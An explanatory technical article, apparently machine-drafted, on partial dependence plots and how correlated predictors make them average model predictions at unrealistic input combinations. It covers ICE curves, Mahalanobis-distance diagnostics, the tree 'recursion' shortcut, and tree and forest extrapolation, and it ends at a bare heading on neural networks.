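# Partial dependence plots with correlated predictors: extrapolation beyond the data and the conditional alternatives

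## What does a partial dependence plot show?

A partial dependence plot shows how a fitted model's average prediction changes as one input varies. Friedman (2001) introduced it in *Greedy function approximation* for models too complicated to understand from their formulas, such as sums of many decision trees, but it works with any predictive model. The horizontal axis shows the input's values. To find the height of the curve at a given value, the analyst assigns that value to every case in the data, leaves the other inputs unchanged, runs the model on the altered cases and averages the predictions. For some models the curve has exactly the right shape. But when inputs are correlated, many of the altered cases are combinations that never occur in the data, and the curve can be misleading.

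### Six cases and a simple model

A learning algorithm starts with a table of past cases, such as houses, patients or insurance policies. For each case, the table records an outcome and several *predictors* (often called "features"), the input variables that might help predict the outcome. The algorithm uses the table to produce a prediction function f, the *fitted model*, which takes a set of predictor values and returns a predicted outcome. Anyone explaining the model treats f as fixed and examines its predictions for different inputs.

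To illustrate the method, suppose we have six cases with two predictors, and the fitted model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂.

| Case | x₁ | x₂ | Prediction for the case | Pair with x₁ set to 1 | Prediction for that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
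| 5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | (1, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | (1, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | | 0.5 |

The *joint distribution* of the two predictors is the set of pairs that occur, with their frequencies. Here there are six pairs, with one case each. The *marginal distribution* of x₂ ignores x₁, and in it 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 each occur a third of the time. A *conditional distribution* of x₂ covers only the cases in which x₁ has a given value or, with so few cases, lies in a given range. Among the cases with x₁ above 0.65, for example, x₂ is always 0.8. If the predictors were independent, the conditional distribution of x₂ would match the marginal one whatever the value of x₁. These two are far from independent, with a correlation of 0.93.

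*Partial dependence* (PD) uses the marginal distribution. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, defines the PD of the first of two predictors as an integral:

PD(x₁) = ∫ f(x₁, x₂) p₂(x₂) dx₂

where p₂ is the marginal density of x₂. In words: hold x₁ at one value, let x₂ run over all the values it takes in the population, and average the predictions, weighting each value of x₂ by how common it is. Since nobody knows p₂ exactly, the analyst replaces the integral with an average over the n observed cases:

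PD(x₁) ≈ (1/n) × [f(x₁, x₂ of case 1) + f(x₁, x₂ of case 2) + … + f(x₁, x₂ of case n)]

The last two columns of the table show this calculation at x₁ = 1. The six predictions add up to 3.0, so their average, the PD, is 0.5. The same steps give 0.25 at x₁ = 0.5 and zero at x₁ = 0, and the whole curve is the straight line 0.5 × x₁. With more than two predictors, x₂ stands for all the predictors except x₁. Each case keeps its own values of these predictors, so the method preserves the correlations among them and breaks only their link with x₁.

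The average counts the point (1, 0.2) twice, although no case resembles it, because both cases with an x₂ of 0.2 have an x₁ of 0.3 or less. The value 1 is slightly above the largest observed x₁, but the same mismatch occurs at observed values. At x₁ = 0.9, which is in the table, the average still includes (0.9, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.5), and neither pair is in the table. Here a formula defines f everywhere, so its value at these pairs is as reliable as elsewhere, but a model fitted to data would be extrapolating.

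PD averages the model's predictions at each value of x₁, which is easy to confuse with setting the other predictors to their average values and then varying x₁. *Green Finance and Carbon Emissions* (2025), an economic analysis that uses PD plots, gives the correct formula but adds that the effects of the other variables are "held at their average levels", which a reader could take to mean the second calculation. The two calculations agree for f = x₁ × x₂ but differ for f = x₁ × x₂². In the latter case, PD at x₁ = 1 is the average of x₂², 0.31, while plugging in the average x₂ gives 0.25.

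### The curves inside the average

The PD curve is the average of n curves, one for each case in the table. Each shows that case's prediction as x₁ varies and its other values stay fixed. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting these curves separately and named them *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves. In the six-case example, the ICE curves are straight lines through the origin, two each with slopes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the PD line has their average slope, 0.5.

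The fan shape means that the effect of x₁ depends on the value of x₂, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Without an interaction, the ICE curves would be parallel, differing only in height. An analyst can't distinguish these cases from the PD curve alone, because a fan and a stack of parallel lines can have the same average.

Goldstein and colleagues used data on house prices in census tracts around Boston to show how much variation averaging can hide. They fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and examined how its predictions of a tract's median home price changed with the age of the tract's homes. The PD curve was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. Some ICE curves rose with age and others fell, and they diverged by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that predictions tended to rise with age for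 tracts with larger homes and fall for tracts with smaller ones.

They also marked each curve with a dot at the case's actual value. That dot is the only point on an ICE curve sure to coincide with an observation. Every other point is the model's prediction for a hypothetical case, and the PD curve consists almost entirely of such predictions.

### Additive and multiplicative models

For two kinds of model the averaging does no harm to the shape of the curve. The first derivation takes one line. Suppose the fitted model is additive, meaning that f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + h(x₂) for some functions g and h. When x₁ is fixed, g(x₁) is the same for every case and passes through the average untouched:

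PD(x₁) = g(x₁) + average of h(x₂)

The second term is a constant, so the PD curve has the same shape as g but may be shifted up or down by that constant. For example, with f = x₁ + x₂ on the six cases, PD is x₁ + 0.5.

If the model is multiplicative, f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) × h(x₂), the same argument gives

PD(x₁) = g(x₁) × average of h(x₂)

so PD recovers g up to a factor. The six-case example is of this kind, with a factor of 0.5. The factor needs some care, however. A negative one turns the curve upside down, and a factor of zero flattens it completely.

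Goldstein and colleagues built an example in which this happens, though they presented it as a lesson about interactions in general. They simulated 1,000 cases with three independent predictors, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome rose by 5 for each unit of x₂ when x₃ was zero or more, and fell by 5 when x₃ was negative. Since x₃ was negative half the time, the average slope for x₂ was zero. They fitted a boosted tree model, and its PD curve for x₂ suggested no meaningful effect. The ICE plot showed one bundle of rising lines and one of falling lines.

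Neither derivation depends on how x₁ and x₂ are related. If f is additive, PD returns the right shape however strongly the predictors are correlated. Kronseder, in *PDP and Correlated Features*, checked this with simulated data that had three standard normal predictors, the first two with a correlation of 0.9, and an outcome equal to their sum plus noise. In 20 simulations, linear models fitted to 500 cases gave PD curves that matched the true straight lines with hardly any variation. The match failed only when x₂ was an exact copy of x₁, in which case the curve for x₁ showed the joint effect of both and the curve for x₂ failed. No plotting method could have fixed this, because two identical columns contain no information about which one matters.

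A linear model is additive by construction, and its formula stays the same in regions without data. Neither property is guaranteed for flexible models, so the linear result is a best case for PD.

### Why Friedman averaged this way

Friedman wanted a way to visualize the gradient boosting models that his paper introduced. Gradient boosting builds a prediction function by adding up many small regression trees, and the sum is often accurate but hard to inspect. A function of one numerical variable can be drawn as an ordinary graph, and a function of two as a contour plot or a surface, but a function of more variables is difficult to draw in full. Friedman therefore plotted the function's dependence on one or two chosen predictors at a time. He wrote that a collection of such plots can seldom give a comprehensive picture, but it can produce helpful clues, especially when the model has no complicated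 interactions.

He reasoned that fixing all the other predictors at particular values makes f a function of the chosen one alone. The form of that function generally depends on the fixed values, but if it does not change too much, the average over those values is a useful summary. This condition concerns interactions, not correlation. As a check, he suggested drawing the curves for a few randomly selected cases and comparing them with the average. The same idea underlies ICE plots, which were named twelve years later.

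One of his examples behaves much like the product in the table. He modelled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the concentrations of other chemicals and the geological setting. A two-predictor PD plot, which averages over all the other predictors, showed a strong interaction between gallium and zirconium. When either concentration was at its lowest, the other had very little effect on the prediction, and that effect grew as the first concentration increased.

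Friedman considered averaging over the conditional distribution of the other predictors instead, but rejected it because the curve would then include apparent effects that come solely from associations between predictors. According to Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook on statistical learning, as relayed by Kronseder, PD shows the effect of a predictor after accounting for the others, whereas the conditional average shows its effect while ignoring them. In the six cases the difference is large. Cases 5 and 6 have an average x₁ of 0.8 and an average prediction of 0.64, while PD at 0.8 is 0.40. The higher figure includes a contribution from x₂, which is high whenever x₁ is high. In general, the two averages agree only if the predictors are independent.

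The term "marginal plot" is ambiguous. Some analysts use it for the average that ignores the other predictors, but Apley points out that the documentation of a popular R package for boosted trees has used it for PD plots.

The way software computes the curve can also mislead. Averaging over the data requires a full pass through the cases for every point on the curve, so Friedman gave a shortcut for trees. The calculation starts at the top of the tree with a weight of one. At a split on the chosen predictor, it follows the branch that fits the value being plotted. At a split on any other predictor, it follows both branches and divides the weight in proportion to the training cases that went each way. The result is the weighted average of the predictions at the ends of the branches.

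When predictors are correlated, the shortcut can give a different result from averaging over the cases. For example, a tree for the six cases might split first on whether x₁ exceeds 0.5 and then, on the upper side, on whether x₂ exceeds 0.65. Only cases 4, 5 and 6 reach the second split, and two of those three have a high x₂, so the shortcut gives the high-x₂ branch a weight of two thirds. The definition of PD requires a weight of one third, because only two of the six cases have a high x₂. Two programs can therefore draw different curves from the same tree and label both "partial dependence".

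### Who relies on these plots

In 2016, Apley called PD plots the most popular way to visualise the effects of predictors in complex models. Goldstein and colleagues report that researchers had by then used them to study a voter mobilisation experiment, forecasts in criminal justice and the distribution of a freshwater eel. Engineers apply them to surrogate models, which are fast approximations of expensive simulations. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn that highly correlated inputs are one of the difficulties for standard explanation methods in that field.

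Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), writing for clinical researchers in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe PD as what the model would predict on average if everyone had a given value of a predictor. They fitted a random forest to 1,189 heart disease records. In the PD plot for ST depression, a measurement from an exercise electrocardiogram, predicted risk rose gradually at first, then steeply beyond 2 mm, and levelled off at about 0.7 above 3 mm. They advise against PD plots when predictors are highly correlated. Their own example may have this problem, since two of the three predictors they plot, ST depression and ST slope, describe the same segment of the electrocardiogram.

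PD plots also have a place in US insurance regulation. State regulators coordinate their work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) gives guidance for reviewing the tree-based models behind car and home insurance rates. It recommends that regulators obtain at least one plot for every variable in the model, with a rational explanation of the relationship. The plot can be a PD plot, an accumulated local effects plot (a later alternative) or a Shapley plot (which divides each prediction among the predictors). This item has importance level 1, which means that regulators need the information before they can begin a review. The guidance is not binding on every filing, but it has shaped practice. According to a draft NAIC manual (2025), NAIC staff initially followed the white paper and its appendices when they reviewed insurers' models.

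NAIC also cautions reviewers that PD calculations "assume independence with other variables in the model". Strictly, the calculation does not require independence, and for an additive model the shape of the plot is correct without it. When predictors are dependent, though, the averaged combinations may not resemble real policyholders. A reviewer could get a first indication of this from the correlations between the predictors, but the guidance puts the correlation matrix at level 3, among the items that regulators typically request only if earlier answers have left concerns unresolved.

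## Why does the average include unrealistic input combinations?

A table of 1,000 cases contains at most 1,000 different combinations of predictor values. To draw a PD curve with a point at every observed value of x₁, the analyst pairs each of those values with the other predictor values of every case, then runs the model on up to a million combinations. If x₁ is independent of the other predictors, the new combinations resemble cases that happened not to be in the sample, but if it is strongly correlated with them, many of the combinations resemble no case in the population.

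The densities show where the change comes in. The joint density of two predictors is always a product:

p(x₁, x₂) = p₁(x₁) × p(x₂ given x₁)

PD replaces the conditional density p(x₂ | x₁) with the marginal density p₂(x₂), so the points behind a PD curve follow p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂), the *product distribution* of the two marginals. An analyst can draw a sample from it by shuffling only the x₁ column of the data. Each column still holds the same values, so checking each predictor's range or histogram won't reveal unrealistic combinations.

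Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue against explanation methods that break up the data in this way. They simulated two predictors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The original points lay along the diagonal of the unit square, while the shuffled points filled the square.

### Two normal predictors with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both standard normal and have a correlation of 0.9. Among real cases with x₁ = 2, x₂ is normal with a mean of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or a standard deviation of 0.44. So 95% of these cases have an x₂ between 0.95 and 2.65.

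The PD at x₁ = 2 instead uses the standard normal distribution for x₂, and only 17% of that distribution falls between 0.95 and 2.65. Half of the PD points have a negative x₂, which is more than four standard deviations below the mean of x₂ among cases with x₁ = 2. Only about one in 55,000 real cases with x₁ = 2 has a negative x₂. A data set of a million cases would most likely contain none with x₁ close to 2 and x₂ below zero.

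The mismatch grows towards the ends of the curve. At x₁ = 0, 61% of the PD points fall in the band that holds 95% of real cases. The share drops to 44% at x₁ = 1 and to 3% at x₁ = 3. How much this distorts the curve depends on what the model predicts at the unrealistic points.

A model can still separate the effects of two predictors that are this strongly correlated. Apley illustrated the extrapolation problem with 200 cases scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁. The scatter was narrow enough that the average at x₁ = 0.3 included points in regions without any data, but wide enough for a model to tell the effects of x₁ and x₂ apart.

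### A measure for any number of predictors

With ten predictors there is no simple band to draw. Statisticians use the *Mahalanobis distance* instead, which measures how far a point is from the centre of the data in standard deviations, after allowing for correlations. For two standard normal predictors with correlation ρ, its square is

D² = x₁² + (x₂ − ρx₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

The first term measures how unusual x₁ is, and the second how unusual x₂ is for a case with that x₁. If the predictors are normal, a larger D² always means a lower density. Each term averages 1 among real cases, so D² averages 2. With d predictors it averages d.

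We can find the average for PD points by taking the terms in the opposite order, with the plotted predictor last. The other d − 1 predictors contribute d − 1 on average, the same as for real cases, because PD doesn't change their joint distribution. The last term is the squared difference between x₁ and its prediction from a linear regression on the other predictors, divided by the residual variance of that regression.

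Let x₁ have a variance of 1, and let R² be the share of it that the regression explains. Among real cases the gap has a variance of 1 − R², so the last term averages 1. Among PD points x₁ has nothing to do with the regression's value, so their variances add up to 1 + R². The average becomes

average D² = (d − 1) + (1 + R²)/(1 − R²) = d + 2R²/(1 − R²)

With a correlation of 0.9, R² is 0.81 and the average for PD points is 2 + 8.5 = 10.5, compared with 2 for real cases. The 10.5 is an average over the whole curve, with each x₁ weighted by how common it is. At x₁ = 2 alone, the average is 26 for PD points and 5 for real cases.

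| Correlation of two normal predictors | Average D² of PD points (real cases: 2) | Share of PD points in the band that holds 95% of real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 100.5 | 16% |

The excess over d is moderate up to a correlation of about 0.7, then climbs steeply. It depends only on R², regardless of the number of predictors. It equals 2 × VIF − 2, where VIF is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), which regression software often reports.

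R² has to come from a regression on all the other predictors together, because pairwise correlations can be low even when R² is high. Take a model that predicts a household's savings from its total spending and from the four kinds of spending that make up the total. If the four parts are independent and equally variable, the variance of the total is four times that of each part, and its correlation with each is 1/√4 = 0.5. The parts have zero correlation with each other, so 0.5 is the highest correlation between any two predictors. But the total is exactly the sum of the parts, so R² is 1 and the formula divides by zero. At practically every PD point for the total, the parts don't add up to the total. With 25 parts instead of four, each correlation with the total would be only 0.2. The correlation matrix that US insurance reviewers can request would not reveal this dependence.

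Leaving one of the four parts out of the model helps only partly. R² falls to 0.75, and the average D² is 10, compared with 4 for real cases.

A low R² from a linear regression doesn't rule out the problem either, because it only measures straight-line relationships. If x₁ is standard normal and x₂ = x₁², the correlation is zero, although every real case lies on a parabola. A more flexible regression of x₁ on x₂ would also have an R² of zero, since x₁ is equally likely to be the positive or negative square root of x₂.

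### Rare, unobserved and impossible combinations

A normal distribution has some density everywhere, so in the example with a correlation of 0.9, the pair (2, −2) is extremely rare but possible. Other combinations can't occur at all. Hooker and Mentch describe a model that includes both gender and pregnancy status, where shuffling makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The bike rental data that Kronseder used contains both season and month. To compute the PD for winter, the analyst assigns "winter" to every day of the year, including days in July.

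Some combinations fall between these cases because they are missing from the data but possible. Goldstein and colleagues modelled a depression trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Each patient's ICE curve for treatment includes a prediction for the treatment that patient did not receive, which is what a clinician wants to know. If the trial assigned treatments at random, similar patients received the other treatment, and their data support the prediction.

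An analyst's options depend on whether the combination is rare, unobserved or impossible. More data will eventually cover a rare combination. An unobserved one may need a different kind of data collection, such as an experiment that sets x₁ independently of the other predictors. An impossible one, such as a pregnant man, has no outcome to collect, so the model's prediction can't be right or wrong, and averaging it into the curve adds a meaningless number.

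An analyst can't always tell from the data alone whether a missing combination of inputs is impossible or just rare. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which x₁ and x₂ ranged from −1 to 1 but were never both positive. Someone who saw only those cases could conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 0.3% of the population falls in the empty quadrant, but would need knowledge of the subject to conclude that none does.

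Summary measures can understate the extrapolation. In the same simulation, the correlation is only −0.36, and the formula gives an average D² of 2.3 for PD points, close to the average of 2 for actual cases. But x₂ is positive in a third of the cases, so at every positive value of x₁, a third of the PD points fall in the quadrant where both predictors are positive and no case can exist.

### Ways to detect the problem

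A sensible start is to measure how strongly the plotted predictor depends on the others. Ordinary correlation doesn't apply to unordered categories, so Kronseder used a contingency coefficient for pairs of categorical predictors. For a numeric predictor and a categorical one, she took the square root of the share of the numeric predictor's variance that the category explains. Season and temperature scored 0.83 on this 0-to-1 scale. A high score shows only that a problem is likely. The methods below check individual points, so an analyst can apply them to the points behind each part of the curve and report the share that fail.

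One old criterion for extrapolation uses the *convex hull* of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every case. A point is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training cases. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) cites King and Zeng's definition of extrapolation as prediction outside the hull, but suggests low density of training cases as an alternative criterion.

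There are good reasons to prefer density to the convex hull. The hull includes gaps in the data. In the simulation with the empty quadrant, it cuts diagonally across that quadrant and includes half of it. With many predictors, the hull can also exclude realistic cases. If there are 100 training cases and 50 independent predictors, a new real case has a 63% chance of falling outside the observed range of at least one predictor, which is enough to put it outside the hull.

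Density-based methods measure how many training cases lie near a point. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), on models that simulate materials atom by atom, describes a method by Zeni and colleagues that estimates the density at a new point from its nearest training cases. Their measure closely tracked the disagreement among models trained on different subsamples of the data, which suggests that low density is a useful sign of unreliable predictions, at least in that field. The article also mentions a method by Schultz and colleagues that also sets the threshold for "too far from the data" automatically. Density is harder to estimate with more predictors because the cases spread out and even the nearest ones are far away.

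Hooker (2004), in *Diagnosing extrapolation*, turned density estimation into a classification problem. The method compares two explanations for a point: it came from the same distribution as the data, or from a uniform distribution over the whole range of the predictors. If P(x) is the density of the data and U(x) the uniform density, the score is

R(x) = U(x) / (U(x) + P(x))

The score R, which is unrelated to R², is near 0 where data are plentiful and near 1 where they are absent. For the two normal predictors, with a uniform distribution over the square from −3 to 3, the typical real case (2, 1.8) has a score of 0.36. The point (2, 0), in the middle of the PD points for x₁ = 2, has a score above 0.999.

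Nobody knows P(x) for real data, but a classifier can estimate the score directly. The analyst labels the training cases "real", adds artificial points from the uniform distribution, and trains a classifier to separate the two. Hooker used CART, a standard decision-tree algorithm, and modified it to use the exact formula for the uniform distribution, so it needs no artificial points. The tree divides the space into boxes and marks each as well or poorly covered by the data.

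*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* applied the version with artificial points to two normal predictors. Some real cases at the sparse ends of the distribution fell in boxes marked as extrapolation. The paper defends marking them this way because predictions there deserve caution even for a real case. The score also depends on the size of the square. Doubling the length of its sides would lower the score of (2, 1.8) from 0.36 to 0.12.

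For a PD plot, it makes sense to replace the uniform points with the points the plot uses. The analyst shuffles the x₁ column, labels the resulting rows "reshuffled" and trains a classifier to tell them from the real ones. If the classifier does no better than chance on fresh rows, either the product distribution resembles the data or the classifier is too weak to find the difference. With a correlation of 0.9, even the best possible classifier would be right only about 76% of the time, because many reshuffled points land near the diagonal and look real. The curve can therefore have a serious problem at its ends even when the classifier's accuracy is well below 100%.

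ICE curves can help detect extrapolation without an extra model. If each curve has a dot at the case's actual value, long stretches without dots suggest extrapolation. In the simulation with the empty quadrant, Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by the sign of x₂. The curves for positive x₂ extended to the right of zero but had dots only to the left. A similar gap appeared in real data, where a neural network predicted the quality of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines from their chemistry. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted score fell and then rose as pH increased, but the part where the score rose had no dots.

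An empty stretch on a single curve means little, since each curve has only one dot. It suggests extrapolation only if the curves for similar cases also have no dots there. An analyst can check this by colouring the curves by one other predictor when that predictor is the important one, but this can miss a dependence that involves several predictors at once. Hooker and Mentch drew their ICE curves solid only over the range that x₁ can take given the other predictors. They knew this range because they had simulated the data. With real data, an analyst would have to estimate it.

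### The choice of grid

The *grid*, the set of x₁ values at which the PD curve is evaluated, determines how much of the plot comes from poorly supported regions, though it doesn't change the curve's height at any given x₁. A grid at quantiles of the data puts most of its points where most cases are, while an evenly spaced grid covers the tails as densely as the centre.

For the two normal predictors, a third of the points on an even grid from −3 to 3 are below −2 or above 2, where fewer than 5% of real cases lie. The average D² of the PD points is 21, twice the 10.5 for a quantile grid. According to the reference page for *sklearn.inspection.partial_dependence*, the PD function in the Python library scikit-learn, the default grid has 100 values between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which are −1.64 and 1.64 in this example. This narrower range lowers the average D² to about 10, but at its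 two ends only 26% of the PD points fall in the band that contains 95% of real cases.

Quantile grids leave few points in the tails, and the software joins neighbouring points with a line. Kronseder warns that this line can suggest an inappropriate relationship where observed values are far apart. Goldstein and colleagues marked the deciles of the data along the horizontal axis, which shows readers how sparse the data are.

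Any coarse grid can also miss real features of the model. In *WOODELF++*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) describe a model of television ratings with a sharp peak between 11:30 and 13:00, which a grid of one point every four hours would skip. For models made of decision trees, they propose using the split thresholds as the grid, because the prediction can only change there. In a fraud detection data set, 66 thresholds reproduced the curve for transaction amount exactly, whereas 100 evenly spaced points missed some of its jumps. Using the thresholds makes the plot match the PD function, but that function still averages over the product distribution.

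### The "recursion" shortcut for trees

Friedman's shortcut for trees, which weights branches by their share of the training cases, doesn't always average over the product distribution. The scikit-learn user guide chapter *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* calls the shortcut "recursion" and the average over the cases "brute". The library uses recursion by default for tree models that support it. The chapter warns that correlated predictors lead to "absurd data points" and that the two methods will then probably disagree.

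*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which the shortcut's result depends on the order of the splits.

| | Low x₂ | High x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Low x₁ | 20% of cases, prediction 10 | 10% of cases, prediction −5 |
| High x₁ | 10% of cases, prediction −5 | 60% of cases, prediction 10 |

30% of cases have a low x₂, so the PD at low x₁ is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5. Two different trees can produce these predictions. If the tree splits on x₂ first, the shortcut weights the branches by 30% and 70% and gives the correct −0.5. If it splits on x₁ first, only cases with a low x₁ reach the split on x₂. Two thirds of them have a low x₂, so the shortcut gives 5. The trees make identical predictions for every input, but the shortcut gives them values of opposite sign at low x₁.

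The 5 is the average over the conditional distribution, since it uses only cases that have a low x₁. So the shortcut avoids some unrealistic combinations, but only where the plotted predictor comes early in the tree. In a model with hundreds of trees, the result is an uncontrolled mixture of marginal and conditional averages. Liu and colleagues proved that the error persists however large the sample is.

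They also measured the effect on 96 public data sets, using boosted trees. They used the PD functions to calculate how much each predictor or interaction contributes to the predictions. The shortcut changed at least one of the leading contributions by more than 30% in 33 of the data sets. In the California house price data, it reduced latitude's contribution by 43%. An exact average over 100 randomly chosen cases produced errors of more than 30% in only 9 data sets. The shortcut and the exact average always agree when each tree has a single split, because no earlier split can disturb the weights.

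In scikit-learn, the data passed to the function supply the values of the other predictors under "brute", but under "recursion" they only determine the grid, and the averages always reflect the training cases. An analyst who passes in one subgroup to get its PD curve would, by default, get the curve for the whole training population from a supported tree model. According to its reference documentation, scikit-learn switches to "brute" if the user supplies case weights. According to *Partial Dependence Trees*, the R package gbm also uses recursion for boosted trees, and the pdp package does so by default for models that support it.

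The argument for the shortcut was speed, but newer algorithms have weakened that argument. Wettenstein and colleagues computed PD curves with five grid points for all 397 predictors in a data set of 472,432 rows. In scikit-learn, the shortcut took 3.3 seconds and the exact method took almost an hour. Liu and colleagues' exact algorithm took 99 seconds, and WOODELF++ took 14.5 seconds.

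## What do fitted models predict away from the data, and how does that distort the curve?

When a model has no training cases near a point, its prediction there depends more on the learning algorithm than on the data. Decision trees predict the average of training cases that may be far away. Neural networks fitted to similar data sets can give very different predictions there. A linear model extends its formula, which works well if the formula is right. With strongly correlated predictors, a PD curve averages many such predictions, so its errors depend on the type of model.

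Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, derived how a model's errors enter the curve. Suppose an analyst refits the model to many fresh data sets and calculates PD each time on cases that the model was not trained on. Then

average error of PD at x₁ = average over p₂ of [average prediction at (x₁, x₂) − true value at (x₁, x₂)]

The average on the right uses the marginal distribution p₂, while an ordinary accuracy test uses real cases. For the two normal predictors with a correlation of 0.9, 83% of the PD points at x₁ = 2 lie outside the band that holds 95% of real cases. The model can make large errors at those points that the accuracy test doesn't detect.

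### Several functions can fit the same cases

Suppose every case lies on the line x₂ = x₁, and the outcome is twice the shared value. At least three simple functions fit these cases perfectly.

| Function | Prediction at (1, 1), on the line | Prediction at (1, 0), off the line | PD curve for x₁ if x₂ averages zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 1 | x₁ |
| 2 × x₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 × x₁ |
| 2 × x₂ | 2 | 0 | 0 (flat) |

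For any number a, the function a × x₁ + (2 − a) × x₂ also fits every case, and its PD curve for x₁ has a slope of a, which could be negative. Collecting more cases on the line can't rule out any of these functions.

The learning algorithm determines the choice. Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, gives x₁ + x₂ because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². For a decision tree, the two predictors are equally useful at every split, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. If it always uses the first column, the PD curve for x₁ rises with a slope of about 2 and the curve for x₂ is flat.

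With a correlation of 0.9, the cases scatter around the line, and a linear regression with enough of them can distinguish x₁ + x₂ from 2 × x₁. Flexible models can still differ widely where data are scarce. For example, two models could make identical predictions except where x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 1.5, where one predicts 1 unit more. Only about one real case in 2,500 lies in that region, so a data set of 1,000 cases probably contains none, and in that case both models would be equally accurate on it. But 69% of the PD points for x₁ = 2 lie there, compared with 7% for x₁ = 0 and almost none for x₁ = −2. The two PD curves therefore almost coincide at x₁ = −2 and are 0.69 apart at x₁ = 2.

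This freedom also allows deliberate deception. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) showed in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that changing only a model's predictions away from the data can flatten its PD curve while its predictions for real cases barely change.

### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree splits the predictor space into boxes, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each leaf. The leaves cover the whole space, and each contains at least one training case. A leaf that includes an empty corner therefore also contains training cases from outside that corner, however far away they are.

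Suppose the two normal predictors have a correlation of 0.9 and the true outcome is x₁ + x₂. At (2, −2), the correct prediction is zero. If the tree's leaf containing this point is a narrow vertical strip around x₁ = 2, its cases have an average x₂ of 1.8, so the tree predicts 3.8. If the leaf is a horizontal strip around x₂ = −2, its cases have an average x₁ of −1.8, so the tree predicts −3.8. A random forest averages many trees, so the errors cancel at this point if the two kinds of strip are equally common, though this cancellation depends on the symmetry of the example.

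In 2016, Apley fitted a single tree to his 200 cases near the line x₂ = x₁. Both predictors ran from about 0 to 1, and each included normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The outcome was x₁ + x₂² with no noise, so cross-validation favoured a very detailed tree. He pruned it to 100 leaves, an average of two cases each.

The PD curve for x₁ should have been a straight line, but it was much too high around x₁ = 0.2. Apley traced the error to the upper left corner of the scatter plot, where x₁ is low and x₂ is high. At (0.2, 0.8), for example, the correct value is 0.2 + 0.8² = 0.84. The real cases with an x₂ of about 0.8 also have an x₁ of about 0.8, so their outcomes are around 1.44. A tree that groups the corner with those cases predicts about 1.44 there too, which is about 0.6 too high.

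The PD curve for x₂ had the opposite error and was too low at small x₂, because of the lower right corner. At (0.8, 0.2), the correct value is again 0.84, but the real cases with x₂ near 0.2 have outcomes around 0.24. We would expect both errors from a tree that mostly used x₂ to divide up the corners. A tree that used x₁ instead would have erred in the opposite directions. An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot of the same tree, which uses only predictions close to the data, was near the true curve for both predictors.

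Hooker and Mentch studied random forests with an even simpler outcome, x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect. They generated 200 cases with both predictors spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and repeated this 100 times. The lines joining points with equal predictions should therefore have been vertical. They were roughly vertical where there were data but became diagonal in the empty corners.

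Random forests usually consider a random subset of the predictors at each split, so many trees split on x₂ even when it is irrelevant. In the lower right corner, at (0.9, 0.1), a leaf shaped like a vertical strip predicts about 0.9, which is correct. A horizontal strip predicts about 0.1, because the real cases with a low x₂ also have a low x₁. The forest's average is in between, so the PD curve for x₁ is too flat, and the curve for x₂, which should be flat, slopes upwards. Averaging over more trees doesn't help, because the errors in each corner all have the same sign.

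Hooker and Mentch also simulated a larger problem with ten predictors, 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions. The outcome was a weighted sum of the predictors plus noise. The first five predictors all had a coefficient of 1, and only x₁ and x₂ were correlated, again at 0.9. The forest's PD curve for x₁ was slightly better than with independent predictors. Forests tend to flatten PD curves at the ends because a leaf at the edge of the data averages over cases further in. When x₁ and x₂ rise together, their combined effect on the outcome is stronger, so the trees split on them more often, and the resulting narrower leaves flatten the curve less.

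That improvement can mislead readers because the curves for x₃, x₄ and x₅ keep their flattened ends. As a result, x₁ seems to matter more than they do, although all four predictors have the same coefficient. Someone comparing the plots would rank the predictors wrongly even though each curve has about the right shape.

### Neural networks

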